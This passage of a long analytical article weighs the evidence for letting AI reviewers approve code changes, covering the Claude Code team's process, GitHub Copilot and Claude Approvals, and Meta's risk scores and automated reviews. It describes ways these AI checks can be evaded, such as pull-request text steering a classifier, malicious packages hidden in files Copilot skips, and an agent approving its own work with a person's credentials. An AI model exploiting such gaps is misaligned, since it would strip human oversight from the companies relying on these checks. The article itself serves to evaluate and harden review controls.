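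The rule has two weak points. First, if the reviewer's score varies between identical runs, as the scores of Bjarnason and colleagues' coding agents did, a useless edit could raise the score nearly half the time when the team tests it only once. The team would need to repeat the runs or require a gain larger than the usual variation. Second, a reviewer could score perfectly on past incidents by objecting to every change, so a good test set also needs harmless changes that the reviewer should not object to.

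Past incidents also can't represent faults that nobody has noticed yet. The test set grows only after something has gone wrong for a user or an employee.

### What the fall in reverts can support

From June to September 2026, the number of pull requests merged into Claude Code more than doubled, while the share that the team reverted fell by more than 40%. On this measure, the team stayed well within its guardrail. These figures are good evidence that a team can run such a process at high volume without an obvious collapse in quality, but much weaker evidence that going without human approval made no difference.

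The number of reverts may have risen. If the team merged exactly 100% more pull requests and reverted a 40% smaller share of them, it made 20% more reverts in September than in June (2 × 0.6 = 1.2). The share would have had to halve for the number to stay level. The share measures how risky a typical change is, but customers experience the total number of faults.

The share of pull requests that are reverted also depends on how engineers divide their work. If a team merges 1,000 pull requests and reverts 50, its revert rate is 5%. If it splits the same work into 2,000 smaller pull requests and still reverts 50, the rate falls to 2.5%, even though the code is no better. Splitting changes is a good idea because smaller ones are easier to review and undo, but the lower rate isn't evidence of who should approve them.

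Several other things changed over the same months, and there was no control group. Anthropic's models improved, and a better model writes fewer bugs under any system of review. According to the commentary by claudenews, the team may also have become better at choosing low-risk work for its agents, and feature flags may have contained failures before anyone counted them as incidents.

The way the team recovers from mistakes adds to the uncertainty, because engineers can deal with a bad change without reverting it, by switching off a feature flag or shipping a fix. If the team did this more often over the summer, its revert rate would have fallen even if its changes were no better.

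Counting reverts also misses faults that nobody noticed. The spring regressions are a reason to take this seriously, and it matters more for an agent than for most software. An agent that has become slightly worse at long tasks still gives answers, so it leaves no error report as a crash would, and users may blame their own instructions or bad luck.

For a more direct test, the team could send a colleague a random sample of the changes classified as needing no approver and count the serious faults the colleague finds. Comparing revert rates between tiers wouldn't answer the question, because the classifier is designed to send riskier changes to people.

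The comparison also depends on how thorough human review is in practice. Reviewsaur's *The State of Code Review 2026* (2026) examined 77,949 merged pull requests in 261 repositories and found that 62% of approvals contained no words. Reviewers formally requested changes on only one merged pull request in 23. Reviewsaur sells a tool that quizzes people on the changes they approve, so it has an interest in these findings, and a reviewer can read a change carefully and still approve it without comment. But if many approvals at Anthropic were equally brief, the team may have lost little by dropping them.

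### Every reviewer is Claude

The team doesn't regard its process as finished. InfoQ reports that the team acknowledges it still lacks a control, and the team's post ends by asking readers what it has got wrong. In answer, paddo says that the bug-hunting agents, the voting agents and the security reviewer all use Claude, which also wrote most of the code, so five copies of Claude would share any blind spot it has.

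An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose a single agent misses one bug in five by chance. If five agents err independently, all five will miss only one bug in 3,125. Now suppose 5% of bugs belong to a type that Claude never detects. Copies of Claude will all miss these, however many are added, so about 5% of bugs will get past the five agents, almost all of them of that type. A sixth copy of Claude would barely change that figure, but adding a different model that catches half of these bugs would cut it to about 2.5%.

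Some of paddo's tests suggest that models have such habits. In tests on real changes from a working codebase, Anthropic's Opus failed the same two tests on one change in all four runs, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon passed them every time. A version of OpenAI's GPT-6 repeatedly dropped an instruction that Anthropic's Sonnet never dropped in 80 runs. Using a second model doesn't fully solve the problem, because all the models failed on one of the changes.

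The main evidence comes from paddo's review log for 20 September to 27 October 2026. In 51 cases, a model from another company reviewed a change that Claude had already reviewed. In 45 of these, the second model found at least one bug that Claude checked and accepted as real, and in 29 it found a serious one. One bug counted a refund twice after the payment service timed out. Another let a user read someone else's files.

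The log has several weaknesses, most of which paddo points out:

- The Claude reviews ran at medium effort, so a more thorough setting might have caught some of the bugs.
- Engineers or agents sometimes added code between the two reviews, so Claude never had the chance to catch a few of the bugs.
- One large pull request accounts for 12 of the 29 reviews that found a serious bug.
- A small model extracted the counts from the reports, and paddo checked only some of them.

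Even without the large pull request, at least 44% of the remaining reviews found a serious bug. But the 44 serious bugs in the log came from only about ten changes, so the 51 reviews provide far less evidence than 51 independent reviews would.

The log also doesn't compare the other model's review with a second review by Claude, which would be the best test of the objection. A second Claude review might have found many of the same bugs, because a model's searches vary from run to run. To learn whether Claude has a blind spot or missed the bugs by chance, paddo would have to give each change to Claude again as well as to the other model, and compare the new findings. Anthropic's reviewer already uses several agents per change, so it probably misses fewer bugs than a single review at medium effort. The log is therefore a good reason to try a second model, but it doesn't show how many bugs Anthropic's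 own process misses.

Other developers have reached the same conclusion from experience. In *My Robot Army*, Bronsdon (2026) describes no longer reading code. Bronsdon instead runs lightweight checks first, gets a review from a second family of models, and requires evidence for each finding, but says a person should still read the code for critical systems.

About one in four of the second model's findings in paddo's log were wrong, and Claude had to weed them out. Claude could wrongly dismiss a finding about the kind of bug it tends to overlook, so adding a second model might not fully solve the problem. Sending disputed serious findings to a person would avoid this, but it would take some of the time the team wants to save.

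The team's tests on past incidents partly address the objection. Each incident is a bug that Claude's reviews failed to stop, so the test set gradually accumulates examples of what Claude misses. A second model could find some of these bugs before they reached a user. Anthropic could measure the benefit fairly cheaply by running another company's model on a sample of changes that had already passed every check.

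### Code that nobody fully understands

Code review also teaches people how the code works, which Wang names as its second purpose, alongside finding faults. When fewer colleagues read each change, they have to learn this another way. InfoQ reports that the team thinks nobody has, or needs, a complete mental model of the codebase. An engineer who needs to understand a particular part can ask Claude to explain it.

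The commentary by claudenews accepts that many teams already manage with a partial understanding of their code, but objects to the stronger claim that this is all they need. If the same model writes the code and explains it, an engineer needs some way to tell when the explanation is confidently wrong. The commentary cites a case from the team's own experience in which a model's neat answer about closing an issue was wrong in a way that affected users.

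How much this matters depends on what the engineer is trying to do. Switching off a flag requires little understanding of the code behind it. Shipping a new fix instead of rolling back requires much more, as does deciding whether data written by a bad version is still correct. An engineer can test Claude's explanation by running the code, but must first think of a test that would fail if the explanation were wrong.

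The loss of understanding could also weaken the human approvals that remain. The classifier saves people's attention for the riskiest changes, such as those to billing. Approvers most need to understand the surrounding code for these changes, but they will have read less of it than before. Anthropic's *The AI-Native SDLC playbook* recommends a similar division to customers, with layers of AI review for most code and human review for regulated and critical code. A company that follows this advice would need to give its approvers time to study the critical code between changes, or their approval could become a formality.

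## GitHub and Anthropic: AI approvals that can open the merge gate

The Claude Code team never counts an agent's approval as a person's. Two products launched in autumn 2026 let other companies choose to count it. GitHub's Copilot can now approve pull requests if a company allows it, and Anthropic's Claude Approvals can approve them under rules that each customer writes.

### Copilot and the required-approvals rule

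A repository's administrator can require a minimum number of approvals before a pull request may merge. If the number is one, GitHub blocks the merge until someone other than the author approves. The rule only counts approvals. GitHub doesn't check whether the approver read the change, and the rule requires the same number of approvals for a spelling correction as for a new refund limit. Administrators can also add a CODEOWNERS file, which lists the people responsible for each part of the code, and require one of them to approve.

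GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (1 September 2026) announced that administrators can let Copilot submit an approval that counts towards the number required to merge. If only one approval is required, Copilot can supply it, and no colleague of the author has to look at the change.

This option is off by default. Every Copilot review now includes an assessment of whether the pull request is ready to approve, but the assessment doesn't count towards the rule. Enterprise administrators can keep approvals off everywhere or let each organisation decide. An organisation can allow them in all, some or none of its repositories, or let each repository decide. Repository administrators can also limit Copilot to certain file paths. If someone pushes new commits after Copilot approves, GitHub dismisses the approval, so an author can't get a harmless version approved and then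 add something else.

The path limits matter because Copilot doesn't read every file. Cornelißen (2026), in *Copilot darf jetzt Pull Requests freigeben*, notes that, according to GitHub's documentation, Copilot skips log files, SVG images and the files that list a program's outside libraries. An attacker could add a malicious package with a familiar-sounding name to one of those library lists. GitHub doesn't document whether Copilot would approve a pull request that changes only skipped files, and Cornelißen suggests trying it in a test repository. Until a company has done so, it should keep these files off the list of paths Copilot can approve. This weakens the case for one use Cornelißen recommends, approving the dozens of routine library updates that a bot can open each week. Other suggested uses, such as giving a lone developer some review instead of none, don't have this problem.

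### The policy file in Claude Approvals

Anthropic launched three agents on 23 November (*Introducing Claude Ship*, 2026). Code Review looks for faults in pull requests. PR Steward pushes fixes for failed checks, merge conflicts and review comments, but can't approve or merge. Claude Approvals, which is in beta, works out who still has to approve and can give an approval itself. It follows a policy file that the customer keeps in the repository.

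Each rule in the file names some paths, sets how many people must approve changes to them, and determines whether Claude may approve, only comment, or block. A rule can also have conditions, which may depend on facts such as how many lines changed or who opened the pull request, or on the result of a Code Review. Other conditions use a classifier, which here is a question in ordinary language that a model answers about the change, such as how risky it is. If several rules match, the strictest applies. Claude can't approve changes to a file that no rule covers.

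Anthropic lists several ways a change can still merge when only its author has looked at it. By default, the author can fill one of the required "seats" without approving anything, so a rule with one seat requires no colleague. Claude Approvals blocks a merge only if the company makes it a required check in GitHub. Letting Claude approve doesn't start a Code Review, so Claude could approve an unreviewed change unless the rule requires a passed review. A company that wants a second person involved can exclude authors from the seats (Cornelißen, 2026, *Claude Ship*).

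One of Anthropic's starter policies lets Claude approve a change once Code Review passes, and then requires only one seat, which can be the author's. In *Claude Approvals: Should AI Approve Your Pull Requests?* (2026), the engineer Daine Mawer objects that under this policy almost any change to an agent's instructions, libraries or automated tests could merge with only the author looking at it. Mawer proposes this rule: "Classifiers can add reviewers. They can never remove them." It would prevent the more serious kind of classifier error, in which a dangerous change gets no independent reader.

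An author can also influence the classifier. Anthropic's documentation, which Mawer quotes, warns that text in a pull request "can steer a classifier's answer". Even an engineer who honestly describes the new refund wording as "a friendlier tone, no change to the rules" can steer the classifier toward the same conclusion. The Claude Code team breaks Mawer's rule by letting its classifier decide that a change needs no approver, but the team protects billing and other critical files whatever the classifier decides.

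### A policy for the refund agent

The shop could write a cautious policy in five rules.

| Files | People required besides the author | May Claude approve? |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers' own documentation | None | Yes, if Code Review passes and the change is under 50 lines |
| Prompts, and documents that the agent retrieves | One, or two if a classifier finds that the edit could change who gets a refund | No |
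| Refund limit, tools, permissions and model version | Two | No |
| Test cases, judges' rubrics, automated checks, coding agents' instructions and the policy itself | Two | No |
| Everything else | One | No |

The first rule covers only documents written for engineers. The refund agent retrieves its refund policy from the customer help pages, so an edit to those pages can change what it pays, even though they may look just as harmless as the engineering documents.

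Under these rules, at least one colleague must review the "look for a way to help" change, even if the classifier misjudges it. The reply-length limit needs review by one colleague, and the other three changes need review by two.

The policy can't replace the shop's offline evaluation because conditions in Claude Approvals can't use the results of automated tests. The shop has to make its refund cases a separate required check in GitHub. Otherwise, the colleague could approve the new wording and the change could merge even if the agent fails the cases about forbidden refunds.

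All five changes still need a reviewer under this policy, so it saves little time. The shop might want to let Claude approve short prompt edits that pass Code Review. To do that responsibly, the shop would need to know how often Claude would approve a bad edit.

### No published accuracy figures

Neither company appears to have published a figure for the accuracy of its AI approvals. GitHub's announcement contains no accuracy data, and two weeks later Pipeline Mag's *GitHub Copilot Can Approve Pull Requests, Then Close Its Own Comments* (2026), an AI-generated article, reported that GitHub had released none for approvals. The only field evidence it found came from a different AI reviewer, whose comments developers rejected more than half the time. That rate measures false alarms, but an approval is dangerous when the reviewer misses a fault and therefore doesn't comment on it.

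Anthropic's launch post repeats the Claude Code team's figures on merges and reverts. The figures are from June to September, before Claude Approvals launched, and from a process in which Claude's approval couldn't replace a person's, so they provide almost no evidence about how accurate Claude's approvals are.

Anthropic's own use of the product is no more informative. *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes one case, in which misleading documentation for an Anthropic data service had confused a customer. Claude opened a pull request to correct it, Code Review found nothing serious, a documentation reviewer signed off, and the change passed Claude Approvals and merged that evening. Because a person approved the change, even this chosen example doesn't show Claude approving alone.

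### Running the policy beside human reviewers

A company can collect its own evidence by running Claude Approvals in observe-only mode. The check reports what the policy would have decided, but Claude approves nothing and the existing rules still apply. Anthropic recommends that most customers start in this mode.

Suppose the shop runs the looser policy in this mode for 500 pull requests while colleagues review them all as usual. The figures here are invented.

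| | Colleague approved | Colleague refused |
|---|---|---|
| Policy would have let the change merge without a colleague | 291 | 9 |
| Policy would have required a colleague | 180 | 20 |

The policy and the colleagues disagreed on 189 changes, but 180 of these disagreements would only have taken some reviewing time. The shop should read the other nine, in the top right corner, and ask why the colleague refused each one. Suppose four refusals were about style, two were about work that another engineer had already done, and three were about real faults, including a prompt edit that loosened the refund rules. The looser policy would then have saved a colleague's review on 60% of changes and let through three faults that people caught, or 1% of the changes it approved. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 0.2% to 2.9%.

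The shop could then tighten the rule that let the prompt edit through. It would have to test the revised rule on new pull requests, because a rule written to catch three known faults will naturally catch those three.

Comparing final decisions would also count most refusals as approvals, because a colleague usually asks for a correction and then approves the corrected version. The shop should record the colleague's first decision and compare it with the policy's decision on the same version of the code.

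The result could also make the policy look better than it is, for two reasons. First, Claude posts the policy's decision and its reasons on the pull request, where the colleague can read them. A colleague who sees that the policy would have approved the change may read less carefully and refuse less often. The shop could avoid this by giving some colleagues a copy of the change without Claude's comments. Second, colleagues also miss faults, and a fault that both they and the policy missed counts as agreement. To look for these faults, the shop could copy old pull requests that caused incidents into a test repository and check whether the policy would approve them. It should also track which of the 291 agreed approvals it later had to undo.

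*Claude Approvals 的 observe 模式，不等於零副作用* (ryanvale, 2026) points out that observe-only mode also has side effects. Adding the policy file can stop automatic Code Reviews of pull requests whose files all fall under the policy, unless a matching rule keeps them on. A team that overlooked this would weaken its review process while trying to measure it. The check also usually ends as "neutral", which GitHub treats as passing, so an engineer could mistake it for an approval.

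In October 2026, Anthropic put the average price of one Code Review at $15 to $25, so reviewing 500 pull requests once each in the trial would cost $7,500 to $12,500. It would cost more if the shop ran a new review after every correction. That is cheap if it prevents a few weeks of forbidden refunds, but a small team may prefer to test the policy on its riskiest files first.

### When one model writes, repairs and approves

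Separation of duties means that no one person can take a change from first draft to release. Companies use it to prevent fraud as well as mistakes, because a dishonest engineer would need to deceive or recruit a colleague.

Claude Ship can weaken this without anyone intending it. When an engineer types "/ship", Claude Code opens a pull request in the engineer's name, reviews it and fixes the problems it considers real. Osmani explains that it then watches the pull request for up to seven days and responds to failed checks and comments. If Claude also wrote the code, and the policy has one seat and lets Claude approve, then Claude has written, reviewed and approved the change. The engineer fills the seat as the author, so the record shows one responsible person, who may not have read any of the change.

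As paddo argued about the Claude Code team, copies of one model can share a blind spot. Fraud is a different problem, because a dishonest author who finds a description that misleads Claude can reuse it on every change, and no one will question the repetition. A colleague brings separate knowledge and can ask the author what a change is for. Copilot raises a similar concern because, according to Pipeline Mag, a second update in September lets it mark its own review comments as resolved and write the commit message for its own fix.

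In its advice to companies adopting coding agents, Anthropic is firm on this point. It warns that GitHub can count a bot's review towards a plain number of required approvals, and that separation of duties holds only if the rules require a person. It recommends several settings:

- Require approval from code owners, give every path an owner, and make sure the owners are people.
- Dismiss approvals when new commits arrive. Otherwise an agent could push a "fix" after the colleague has finished reading.
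- Turn off the option to bypass the rules.
- Keep the owners' login credentials away from agents. An agent that had them could approve its own work, and GitHub would record a human approval.

A company that followed all of this would never let Claude's approval replace a person's, which is the main thing Claude Approvals offers. It could still use the product to add reviewers to risky changes. A company can reconcile the two pieces of advice only by deciding for each path whether Claude's approval is enough. The refund shop could require a human owner's approval for everything except its engineers' documentation and accept that duties aren't separate there.

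### Who may edit the policy

Anyone who can loosen the policy can remove the human reviewer from every later change. Claude Approvals reads the policy from the repository's main version, so a pull request can't loosen the rules that apply to it. It also always requires a person to approve changes to the policy, the classifiers, the CODEOWNERS file and the instructions written for Code Review. The shop should still prevent whoever wrote such a change from approving it, because the protection is meant to ensure that a second person reviews it.

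Claude Approvals is perhaps too easy to turn on. Once a company meets the setup requirements, anyone who can merge a policy file into the main version can turn it on. An owner of the company's Claude account can turn it off everywhere.

The list of protected files is short, and Anthropic tells customers not to assume that other files are protected. Mawer notes that the list omits CLAUDE.md, the file of standing instructions that Claude reads before it works on a repository. Code Review also reads this file as background, so one careless line could affect both how Claude writes the next change and how it reviews that change. The "/ship" command does not commit edits to CLAUDE.md, but an engineer can commit them by hand, and the policy then determines who must approve them.

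The refund agent's test cases aren't on the list either. An edit to a test case never reaches a customer directly, but the shop's policy still requires two colleagues to approve it, for the same reason that the Claude Code team protects its CI files.

### Audit rules that require a second person

Many companies have promised, for example in a security certification, a customer contract or an internal rule, that a second person checks every change. They often use the required-approvals setting to keep that promise. Cornelißen is concerned that the setting counts approvals without ensuring that a second person gave them. If Copilot supplies the approval, the setting still shows that the company complies, even though an AI did the check instead of a second person.

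Whether an auditor would accept this depends on the wording of the rule. One that requires "a second person" or "a second developer" plainly excludes Copilot and Claude, while one that requires only "an approval" might allow them. "An independent reviewer" is less clear, but it would be hard to argue that Claude is independent of a change it wrote. Cornelißen advises companies to ask their auditor before turning the feature on. The engineering team shouldn't decide alone, since someone else in the company usually made the promise.

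Some companies with strict rules can't use Claude Approvals because Anthropic doesn't offer it to customers who have turned on its settings for zero data retention or US health-privacy law, or who manage their own encryption keys.

### A named person for production releases

Approving a merge and approving a release can be separate decisions. Anthropic's *CI/CD integration and deployment* recommends giving agents less freedom as a change gets closer to customers, moving from development, where engineers try things out, to staging, a copy of the live system used for testing, and then to production, the live system.

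| Environment | Who approves a release |
|---|---|
| Development | Nobody |
| Staging | The engineer, or whoever approved the merge |
| Production | A named release manager, through a change ticket |

In production, the agent may prepare a release but can't carry it out until the release manager authorises it. A small program checks for the authorisation, and if that program fails to run, the release doesn't happen. The agent may roll back a production release without asking, because the company approved that procedure in advance and rehearses it regularly in staging. Each automated run uses the agent's own identity, so the log distinguishes the agent's actions from the engineer's.

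The refund shop could combine this with AI approvals by having Claude approve some merges and the release manager authorise the finished version. Every release would then have a person who can answer for it, but that person would not fully replace a reviewer. If a release contains 40 merged changes, the manager will probably look at test results and a summary, and could easily miss one sentence in a prompt.

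The arrangement also works only if merging and releasing are separate steps. Some teams have their agent load its prompt directly from the repository's main branch so they can correct it quickly. A merged prompt edit then reaches customers immediately, before the release manager can decide whether to release it. These teams would have to require a person's approval for the merge itself, or change how the agent loads its prompt before letting Claude approve prompt edits.

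## Meta: predicting which changes cause incidents and automating risk review

Meta has published some accuracy figures for its diff risk score, while GitHub and Anthropic have published none for their AI approvals. The score estimates how likely a diff, Meta's word for a pull request, is to cause a serious incident. Like the Claude Code team's classifier, it now helps to determine which changes need a human reviewer. Meta first used it more narrowly, to choose which changes could merge during code freezes, busy periods such as Black Friday when engineers normally stop releasing changes.

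### Labels, inputs and models

Meta investigates every serious incident and records what triggered it, which is often a code change. Serious incidents include those that break a core function with no workaround or cause an important privacy or billing problem. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024) notes that Meta's experts identify the cause by hand, whereas most other research guesses it from the later fix.

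The researchers labelled each past change by whether it had triggered an incident. They trained their models on about 855,000 changes that one part of Meta made between January 2022 and May 2023, of which 1,981 (0.23%) had caused incidents. They tested the models on 181,052 changes from July to October 2023, which included 305 incidents. A model that rated every change safe would be right 99.8% of the time, so the researchers adjusted the training data to contain one incident-causing change for every five harmless ones. They kept the real proportions in the test data.

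They compared six models. The baseline was a logistic regression, which adds up weighted facts about a change and converts the total into a probability. It used about a dozen facts, such as how many files the change touched, whether those files had been involved in earlier incidents, and how experienced the author was. It couldn't account for what the edit did, so it might flag a change that only added comments to a file with a history of incidents.

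The other five used language models, which took the change's title, the author's test plan and the edited code as input. One was StarBERT, a general-purpose classifier. The other four came from two generative models, iCodeLlama and iDiffLlama. Both had trained on Meta's code, and iDiffLlama had also trained on past changes to it. The researchers fed each model's internal representation of a change into a separate small classifier, and they also fine-tuned each model to output the label directly. A fine-tuned model's risk score is the probability it gives to the label 1.

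Meta's gate ranks changes by risk score and holds back the riskiest 5% at weekends, when fewer engineers are available to fix incidents, and the riskiest 10% or 50% during periods when an incident would affect more users. The author of a held change can wait for the freeze to end, rework the change, or ask a manager to let it through.

### What each threshold catches

Holding back a random x% of changes would catch x% of incidents on average. The fine-tuned iDiffLlama caught a much larger share, and it beat the other five models at every level. The counts below are the published percentages multiplied by the 305 test incidents.

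| Changes held | Caught at random | Caught by logistic regression | Caught by fine-tuned iDiffLlama | Still caused by changes that iDiffLlama lets through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (9,053) | 15 | 57 (18.7%) | 80 (26.2%) | 225 |
| 10% (18,105) | 31 | 85 (27.9%) | 129 (42.3%) | 176 |
| 50% (90,526) | 153 | 258 (84.6%) | 270 (88.5%) | 35 |

StarBERT and the two models without fine-tuning did worse than the simple formula at every level.

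The last column matters most for a company that wants to drop human review. If only the riskiest 5% of changes were held, the company would still release the other 95%, which caused almost three quarters of the incidents. Their incident rate was about one in 764, not much lower than the overall rate of one in 594. The safest half had a far lower rate, about one in 2,600, but still caused 35 incidents in three months.

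A stricter threshold catches more incidents, but Meta would have to hold more changes for each additional one. In the first 5% of changes, it would hold 113 for every incident caught. In the next 5% it would hold 185, and between 10% and 50% it would hold 514. If each extra review costs $50 and always stops the incident, each catch costs about $5,700 in the first group, $9,200 in the second and $25,700 in the third. If an average incident costs $20,000, holding 10% of changes is worthwhile, but extending that to 50% is not. If reviewers stop only half of the incidents, all three costs per catch double.

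Amazon's Prime Video has tested a similar classifier. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026) reports that 92.6% of the changes it flagged in held-out data had caused incidents, and that it caught 78.8% of the changes that had caused incidents. These figures are much better than Meta's, but about 5% of Prime Video's changes cause incidents, roughly 30 times the share in Meta's test. If the held-out data had the same proportion, about one in 90 of the changes that the classifier passed would have caused an incident. That is a higher rate than Meta's average with no gate, although the two companies may define incidents differently. Because a classifier can look accurate and still let through too many incidents, a company should check how many the passed changes cause.

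### Rules based on files

Before Meta had a risk model, it asked experts to list the most important file paths and held changes that touched them. *Leveraging Risk Models to Improve Productivity for Effective Code Un-Freeze at Scale* (Mockus, Abreu and colleagues, 2025) tested this rule on past changes. The rule would have held 27.3% of them and caught 38% of incidents, only modestly better than chance. A logistic regression that scored whole changes would have caught 60.8% of incidents while holding the same number of changes.

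This result should concern companies that sort changes by file, as Fetch does. But the experts chose files for their importance, so their list may have covered the more damaging incidents even though it missed many others.

Meta used the change-level model during its winter 2023 freeze and held only 16% of changes. Engineers landed 42% more changes than in the previous year's freeze, and outages fell by 52%. The fall is encouraging, but comparing two winters can't separate the model's effect from other reliability improvements. In an engineering post, Meta (2025) reported 19 uses for its risk tools, including choosing reviewers and deciding which tests to run.

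### From holding risky changes to skipping review

The incidents in Meta's data came from changes that had gone through its usual process, which includes peer review. A low score therefore means a change is unlikely to cause an incident when a colleague reviews it, and the same change could be riskier without that review.

Meta has since begun merging many low-risk changes without review by a colleague. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga et al., 2026) describes RADAR, a system that can approve and merge changes by itself. Over a year, the number of changes per developer had risen by 51%, mostly because of AI agents, and the share that colleagues reviewed within 24 hours had fallen.

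Most changes must pass several checks before RADAR approves them. RADAR excludes some code, including code covered by US financial-reporting law. The change's risk score must be low enough, and an AI reviewer must then find only safe kinds of edit, such as removing unused code, with a confidence of at least 8 out of 10. Automated tests must also be in an acceptable state. Simple transformations that don't use a language model can skip the risk score and the AI reviewer if Meta has approved the transformation itself.

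The score threshold depends on who or what wrote the change:

- For changes by people, only the safest 5% qualify by default. The author can merge at once and have a colleague review the change afterwards, or skip review altogether if the change passes stricter checks.
- For most AI-written changes in the organisations that use RADAR's relaxed settings, the safest 20% qualify.
- For trusted "runbooks", which are standing prompts for one type of code change, the safest 50% qualify. A runbook must have caused no incidents in the past 60 days and had few reverts or rejections.

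Approved changes from bots wait for a set time before they merge, so a person can still stop them.

By the time of the study, RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720. The changes it reviewed had a third of the revert rate of other changes and a fiftieth of the incident rate. At the rate in the 2023 test, that many changes would have caused about 900 incidents, and a fiftieth of that is 18.

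Much of this gap comes from the choice of changes. In the 2023 test, the safer half of changes caused about an eighth as many incidents as the riskier half, even though both halves went through the usual review. RADAR then picks the simplest edits, so its changes would have had a low incident rate with a human reviewer too. The published rates also cover all the changes RADAR reviewed, including more than 200,000 that it did not merge. If the merged changes caused all the incidents, their rate would be about one thirty-first of the rate for other changes.

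Meta also asked experts to look at each incident. According to a footnote, none "were deemed to have been detected by a human reviewer", which seems to mean that a reviewer wouldn't have stopped any of them. This is closer to the evidence a company needs before it drops the reviewer, but the experts made their judgement after the incidents, and their employer built the system.

Meta later relaxed one threshold from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%, and Adams and colleagues report no loss of safety. They don't give a separate incident rate for the changes between those two levels, the only ones the decision affected. A problem among them could be hard to see in the overall average.

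A randomised trial would be more convincing. Meta could send half of RADAR's eligible changes to a colleague for review and compare the incident rates of the two groups. But if the estimate of 18 incidents is about right, these changes cause incidents so rarely that detecting even a doubling of the rate would take roughly 700,000 changes in each group.

In *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*, Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues report a trial at Meta that randomly assigned 15,794 changes from the riskiest 5% either to normal review or to review with an extra reviewer and a warning that the change's author could bypass. In the second group, authors abandoned 13% more changes, and 9.6% more changes ended below the high-risk threshold. The time from publication to merging rose by less than 0.5%.

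These signs are promising, but the reported trial results don't show whether incidents fell. At the 2023 rate, each group would have had about 70 incidents, so only a fall of about a third or more would have been distinguishable from chance. A lower score doesn't prove that a change became safer either, because the author may only have reworded the title or test plan, which are part of the model's input.

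### Why the score may not work for prompts and models

The refund shop would struggle to build such a score for its agent. Meta had 1,981 examples to learn from. If the shop made 1,000 agent changes a year and had incidents at the rate in Meta's training data, it would get about two examples a year.

Borrowing Meta's model might not solve this problem, because both tests of it used code changes at Meta. In the second test, in a different part of the company, Abreu and colleagues found that the model worked almost as well, catching 39.4% of 160 incidents by holding 10% of changes. Meta has built separate models for configuration changes, which alter settings such as the shop's refund limit. It describes these models as less mature, although configuration changes cause many of its incidents.

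Prompt edits could be even harder to score, because they can resemble harmless edits to ordinary code. RADAR's AI reviewer treats edits to comments and documentation as a sign of safety because that text doesn't affect how a program runs, but an agent acts on the text of its prompt. A model trained on code might rate "look for a way to help" as a harmless wording change, although it could be the shop's most expensive edit. A model switch provides even less information for the score, since the whole edit may be a new version number that reveals nothing about how the new model behaves.

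The labels would also be less reliable. If the agent paid forbidden refunds and nobody noticed, the change that caused them would be labeled harmless in the training data, and the risk model would learn to rate similar changes as safe.

The shop would do better to predict risk from how much the agent's behaviour differs between the old and new versions. An employee could read a sample of live conversations after release and label the change, so the shop wouldn't have to wait for an incident. Collecting enough examples to set a threshold with confidence would still take a long time.

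### Automated reviews of new products

Meta has also automated much of its risk review, a separate approval process. Before launching a product or feature, Meta assesses whether the launch could violate privacy, harm children or spread misleading content. A 2012 agreement with the US Federal Trade Commission led to the privacy reviews. Until 2025, people did almost all of the risk review work.

NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy* (2025) revealed Meta's internal plans to automate up to 90% of risk assessments. Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire and, in most cases, gets an "instant decision" that lists the risks and what the team must do about them. The team itself confirms that it has met these requirements before launch. Previously, risk assessors had to approve a launch before it could go ahead.

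People still review some projects, including those with new risks and those whose teams ask for more advice. According to IAPP's *Meta's risk assessment updates look toward holistic approach*, people also assess issues that the automated review flags and areas that it doesn't cover. But NPR reported that human review was no longer the default and that product teams would decide when to use it. A team that doesn't recognise a new risk may therefore not ask for human review.

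The questionnaire has a similar weakness. Suppose the refund shop used one with the question "Does this change collect new personal data?" The team adding the delivery-address tool could truthfully answer no, because the shop already stores addresses. Unless another question covered fraud, the review could miss the main danger.

Current and former Meta employees objected to the plan. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told NPR that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts, and that Meta judges its product teams partly on how quickly they launch. He said some earlier self-assessments had become box-ticking exercises that missed significant risks. A former executive expected that launching faster with less scrutiny would create "higher risks". A current employee close to the reviews called the plan "fairly irresponsible" because reviewers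 provide a human view of how things can go wrong.

Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions and auditing them, and that human experts would handle "novel and complex issues". However, the documents NPR saw showed that Meta was considering automation for AI safety, risks to young people, and violent or false content. A project in one of these areas could be routine, but it is hard to see how the whole area could be low-risk. According to the documents, Meta's Irish headquarters would still make decisions for users in the European Union.

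Katie Harbath, who spent a decade in public policy at Facebook, supported using more AI because people can review only so much, but said people needed to check the systems. Her argument is a reasonable case for automating the routine forms.

Campaigners asked the regulator Ofcom to declare that mostly automated assessments would not normally meet the standard in the UK's Online Safety Act. The Guardian's *UK campaigners raise alarm over report of Meta plan to use AI* (2025) quotes Meta's response: "We are not using AI to make decisions about risk." Meta said its tool only helped teams identify which legal and policy requirements applied. This distinction matters less if the tool finds that no requirement applies and the team launches without anyone else looking at the project, because the tool's finding is then in effect the risk decision. Figueiredo's *Platforms can use AI in risk assessments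 if humans are in charge* (2025) reported that Ofcom officials would accept AI in these assessments as long as people remained accountable.

In October 2025, Meta cut more than 100 jobs in its risk team. According to The Week's *More than 100 risk team employees let go amid AI push* (2025), AI would review low-risk updates, which people would audit later, and people would still review high or novel risks.

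By March 2026, Meta had expanded its privacy reviews into a company-wide programme that handles tens of thousands of reviews a year. In *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review*, Protti (2026), Meta's chief compliance and privacy officer for products, writes that AI does a first pass in most cases, while experts check its accuracy and concentrate on new and high-impact problems. Protti says the system also scans product proposals and looks for problems while engineers write the code. This could catch some risks that a questionnaire would miss. Protti doesn't say whether an expert checks every case before launch or only a sample afterwards, and gives no error rates.

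### Which mistakes Meta can count

Meta can check its diff risk score against the incidents that follow. If a low-scoring change breaks a service, engineers usually notice, trace the incident to the change and record it. Meta can then count this as an error in the score and use it to train the next version. This process misses some faults, and several changes may contribute to one incident, but Meta still gets a useful estimate of how often low-scoring changes cause incidents.

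Mistaken product reviews are much harder to count. If a new feature makes it slightly easier for adults to contact children, the harm may emerge months later, and the victims may not report it. Even if it is discovered, investigators may be unable to tell whether the feature caused it or whether a human reviewer would have objected. Some privacy failures are easier to trace. For example, a bug that exposes users' messages can count as a serious incident in the records Meta uses to train the score.

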